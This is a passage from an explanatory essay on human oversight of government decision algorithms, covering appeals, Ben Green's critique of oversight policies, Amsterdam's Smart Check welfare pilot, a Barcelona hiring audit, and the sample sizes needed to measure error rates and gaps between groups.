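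- **The person can bring fresh evidence, preferably by talking.** Whoever hears the appeal should have had no part in the original decision, and needs the power to look behind the software's result and not just run it again.
- **The agency uses each successful appeal to look for similar errors.** In the main example, appeals fixed 6% of all errors. If 60 of the 300 successful appeals concerned four-weekly wages, and people with that problem appealed and won at the usual rate, about 1,000 people had it. The agency could search its records for the other 940 and pay them without waiting for them to complain.

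South Africa had good reason to run such a search in the grant's first months. In 2020, SASSA rejected 2.1 million applications because the applicants' names appeared in the unemployment insurance database. It later said that up to 85% of those rejections, or 1.8 million, may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa*. Hearing each of these applicants separately would have taken years, while correcting the match and rerunning it would have reached even those who never appealed.

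## Checking the system instead of each decision

Repairing South Africa's database match would have required checking the system instead of each rejection. Ben Green thinks governments should put most of their effort into such checks, starting before they deploy the software.

### Green's two flaws and two stages

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does. Others require that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful".

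One of the two flaws Green finds in these policies is that people can't do what the policies require. Experiments on reviewers largely support this when the reviewer has no extra information. Reviewers may also get worse with practice. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. When the answers later went wrong, they were less able to spot even obvious errors.

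This leads to the other flaw, which is that a promise of human oversight makes a faulty tool look acceptable, so an agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend. If the software then harms somebody, the official who signed the letter takes the blame instead of the managers who bought the software and the company that sold it.

In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score estimating a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as it was not the sole basis for a sentence and came with five written warnings. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) doubt that the warnings make judges sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate such tools and tend to stay close to a number they have seen.

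Green's alternative has two stages. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for this type of decision at all, and produce evidence for any human oversight it proposes. It must then publish this justification and win democratic approval before it adopts the software.

Green would let an algorithm decide alone where the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. The rule used to refuse Joan Pell's rent supplement leaves no discretion, so preventing that refusal would depend on somebody finding the problem with four-weekly wages before the vote.

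### When approval becomes a formality

Green takes American surveillance technology laws as a model, but their record is mixed. San Diego required the city and an oversight board to approve every surveillance technology before use. By the city's count, the law covered more than 300 items, including key cards for municipal buildings. Axios (2024) reports that the council voted to narrow the law after about 18 months. According to KPBS (2024), one councilmember added an exemption for software that police use to analyse data from technology already approved or exempted. The council president objected that such software "supercharges" the technology.

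San Francisco passed a similar law in 2019. Six years later, 31 technologies that the city was already using when the law passed still had no approved plan for their use, according to the San Francisco Controller's Office (2025). The city's auditors also complained that the law treats every technology the same, however little it affects privacy.

A board with 300 items to approve faces much the same problem as Nadia Brook with her 200 refusals a day. It will either delay everything or start approving items without properly checking them. The obvious solution is to review fewer systems more thoroughly, choosing them by what people stand to lose.

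A careful warning achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers piloted GeoMatch, software that helps decide where in the country refugees will live, after a report warned of "a high risk of discrimination", according to Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*.

A more basic objection is that approving a system does not help a person it wrongly refuses. A city council could study the rent supplement software for a year, approve it for good reasons and still leave Joan short of her rent. Green's proposal is about whether a government should use a system, but Joan also needs someone who can change her result. His two stages could therefore replace routine review of every case, but not the appeal.

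### What the totals show and hide

Suppose a benefits agency suspends any claimant who does not answer a letter within 14 days. In June, suspensions in one district rise from 2% of claimants to 9%. An official reading the individual files would not find the problem, because each file shows that the agency sent a letter, received no reply and applied the rule correctly. But an analyst who plots suspensions by district and week would see the jump, make some calls and learn that a new postal contractor is delivering letters ten days late.

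British law already requires public authorities to look for some patterns of this sort, because they must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues recount that in 2020 the Court of Appeal held South Wales Police in breach of this duty. The court did not require proof that the force's facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, only that the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out.

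An analyst can miss a rare mistake. If software wrongly refuses one person in 2,000, an agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year will wrongly refuse 100 people. A team that re-examines 500 random decisions has a 78% chance of finding none of them, since 0.9995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

Totals are also limited by the records used to calculate them. Colin Marsh's hospital stay isn't in any table, and an analyst can't compare people on four-weekly pay with everyone else if the agency records only sex and ethnicity.

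### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran an unusually thorough trial of system-level checking. Caseworkers there check welfare applications for irregularities and can refer them to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the referrals, aiming to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

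The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of past addresses. The designers chose a type of model that lets people see how it reaches its scores, and they left out gender, nationality and age. Any score above 0.56 led to a referral. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, explains that one employee would then check whether the referral made sense, another would investigate and a third would decide. Smart Check therefore selected who faced an investigation but never made automated decisions.

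The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations, so any prejudice in those investigations could affect its scores. The city therefore tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained the results for the first version of the model.

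| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The second row suggests that the model was harder on Dutch applicants, and the others suggest the opposite, as expected when fairness measures conflict. The city chose the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality did almost twice as badly as those with a Western one.

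The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do. The caseworkers erred in the other direction, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data. Suppose the data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of whose files had real problems, and 100 with a Western one, 40 of whose files did. A standard method counts each of the 60 non-Western files with problems as 0.83 of a file and each of the other 40 as 1.25. It counts each of the 40 Western files with problems as 1.25 and each of the other 60 as 0.83. Both groups then have problems in 50 files out of 100, and a model trained on the reweighted data is less likely to treat nationality, or anything correlated with it, as a warning sign.

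This worked on the old applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in the city's tests. But Lighthouse Reports found that parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, did even worse after the change. The city had not checked the results for parents. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026), which tested the method in simulations, warns that it does the most harm to small groups with more true cases, and that neither overall accuracy nor the usual measures of equality between groups reveal this harm.

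In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and the bias reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, but the rate at which investigators found problems barely improved. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the 0.56 threshold was too low, because over half of the training files had real problems while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it is unclear whether it would have removed the new bias.

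The city's own account is more favorable. Openresearch Amsterdam, a municipal research site, reports that the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on wrong flags, but they agree that the project ended because the city could not show that the model did not discriminate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project in November 2023, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

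This was a success compared with other programmes. Amsterdam found the problem within 1,600 applications and acted on it, whereas Australia defended Robodebt for almost three years after newspapers exposed its false debts.

It also exposes a weakness in Green's first stage. In early 2023 the city could have shown a sceptical public a model that treated nationalities equally and beat its caseworkers, and an honest panel might well have approved it. The decisive evidence came only from live use. Approval would therefore have to be provisional, with a second vote after a trial.

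Green's scheme would have required elected councillors to approve Amsterdam's pilot, but the city held no vote beforehand. It did consult its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, who persuaded the designers to drop age and several other variables. In March 2022 the committee asked the city to abandon the project, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead, and told elected councillors only in the month the pilot was due to start.

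The public Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among its advantages and omits the pilot's results.

After the pilot, the city went back to its caseworkers, whose bias had been one of the reasons for building the model. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Checking software this closely is a good idea, but an agency that never tests its staff the same way may keep the worse of the two.

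### An audit of Barcelona's job agency

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a model and everything around it, whereas Smart Check's team tested only a model. Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, finds candidates for employers. An analyst turns each vacancy into search terms, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

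Overall, the process looks fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists look different when broken down by type of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 a year | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
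| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time work and worse for the rest. In two rows, their rate falls below the American four-fifths rule of thumb. A system-level check can reveal this pattern, which no analyst picking one shortlist at a time could see.

The audit also shows how much such a check depends on the records. The agency held no data on candidates' qualifications or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the women and men were equally suited to the jobs, or whether the gap came from the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates. Gender was missing from 24% of records. Nobody kept the search terms or recorded whom the platform left out, and its owner did not disclose how it ranks people.

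The most striking gap was the absence from the records of adults aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or somebody may have deleted their records when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the file with the city's population, since comparing only the people in the file would not have revealed it.

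An audit's results can also depend on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the audit found no record of any deliberate change. Galdón-Clavell therefore wants agencies to monitor such figures continuously. She works for Eticas, which carries out audits and would gain from more demand for them, but her figures support the advice.

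Audits can become a formality as easily as case review can. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Galdón-Clavell cites a study of 391 employers in which only 5% had posted an audit, and almost all the posted audits reported passing ratios.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

An agency can also let software decide most cases and send some to an official. It might choose those cases by how uncertain the software's result is, by whether the result is harmful, or at random.

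Uncertainty seems the natural choice, since it saves staff time for the hard cases. Sargeant and colleagues measure it with entropy. If a model puts the probability that a claim is valid at *p*, then

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

H is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, and 1 when *p* is 50%. If an agency sends every case with H of at least 0.9 to staff, it sends those where *p* is between about 32% and 68%.

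The rule doesn't refer to any group, but it can still affect groups differently. Suppose 1,000 long-settled residents and 1,000 recent immigrants claim a benefit. The model has years of records on the first group and little on the second, so 100 residents and 300 immigrants fall in the uncertain range. If the software pays within a day and staff take six weeks, immigrants are three times as likely to face the longer wait and to have their outcome depend on which official handles their claim.

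Sargeant and colleagues argue that a two-track process like this could be unlawful indirect discrimination in Britain, unless the organisation shows that it is a proportionate way to reduce errors. That would be hard to show if the organisation could instead recalibrate the model for the affected group or use a different threshold. They prefer a design in which officials see the model's prediction in every case, with a yellow flag on uncertain predictions, because everyone then goes through the same process. They don't claim that this produces better decisions. An official who sees a flagged prediction in someone's favour may refuse that person out of prejudice or distrust of the flag.

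The analysis covers hypothetical loan and sentencing cases in which a person always decides. If software decided the cases it was confident about without a person, the two tracks would differ more. The difference could also favour the immigrants, if officials phoned them but only sent the residents a letter.

Software can also be unfair in the cases it decides itself. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) tested a model that predicted people's incomes but made no prediction when its confidence was low. Among the predictions it did make, false negative rates for white men and Black women differed by 40 percentage points. A version that also withheld predictions at high risk of being unfair reduced the range across groups to 20 points, which is still large.

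Above all, sending only uncertain cases to a human reviewer fails people like Joan and Colin. Fixed rules produce no measure of uncertainty, so both refusals would have gone out without review.

Sending every harmful result to a person avoids that problem. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and 20,000 go against the claimant. At 20 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 6,700 hours, or the work of four full-time officials. Many agencies can afford that, but the 20 minutes must include a phone call for the review to help Colin. The agency also has to define "harmful" carefully. The aged care algorithm approves funding for Vera Holt, so a filter that checked only refusals would miss an award that was far too low.

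Reviewing a random sample does not help most people who were wrongly refused, because few of their cases will be in it. But every case has a known chance of selection, so an agency can use the sample to estimate the error rate for all cases, including those the software scored with high confidence. The agency could use both methods, reviewing harmful results to protect people and a random sample to measure how well the whole system works.

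### How many cases to re-decide

The officials who re-decide the sample should contact each claimant, and should not know what the software decided.

If 5% of decisions are wrong, the chance of finding no error in *n* random cases is 0.95ⁿ. With 59 cases it falls below 5%, so a small office could find out in a fortnight that something is wrong. Measuring how much is wrong takes more. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, the agency needs roughly

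*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For a 5% error rate and a margin of two percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0004, or 457 cases. If 23 of them were wrong, the agency could be fairly sure that the true rate was between 3% and 7%. The same sample size would work for 50,000 decisions or five million, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of decisions.

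A gap between two groups is much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of noticing a real difference between error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, using the usual 5% test of significance, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| What the agency wants to learn | Cases in total | One official's time, at an hour a case |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there are errors at all, if 5% are wrong | 59 | 8 days |
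| The error rate, to within 2 points of 5% | 457 | 3 months |
| Whether groups differ, if the rates are 5% and 10% | 860 | 6 months |
| Whether groups differ, if the rates are 5% and 8% | 2,100 | 15 months |
| Whether groups differ, if the rates are 5% and 6% | 16,300 | 10 years |

A large agency can easily review samples of the sizes in the first four rows. Most agencies cannot review a sample as large as the one in the last row, so when a sample shows no difference between groups, there may still be one that is too small for the sample to detect.

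The totals assume that half the sample comes from each group. If one group makes up 2% of claimants, a simple random sample of 2,100 will include about 42 of its members and perhaps two errors, too few for a comparison. The agency would have to deliberately draw about 1,050 cases from that group, which requires knowing who belongs to it. Refusals may also be a small share of all decisions, so they need their own sample too.

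Mistakes by the people who re-decide cases also affect the measured error rate. If they caught every real error but wrongly changed 3% of correct results, a true error rate of 5% would appear to be nearly 8%. A third official could settle the disagreements.

The reversal in Amsterdam's pilot may have been partly luck, so "inconclusive" may have been the right word for it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%. With 800 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, even if the model treated men and women identically.

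To detect a gap of that size reliably, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications, four times as many as it had. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months. If the 1,600 applications came in over three months, as the dates in Lighthouse Reports' account suggest, a year would have brought in about 6,400. The city could have run the model silently alongside the caseworkers and had experts check the results, as it had with the applications from 2021 and 2022. This would have provided the data without exposing anyone to a needless investigation.
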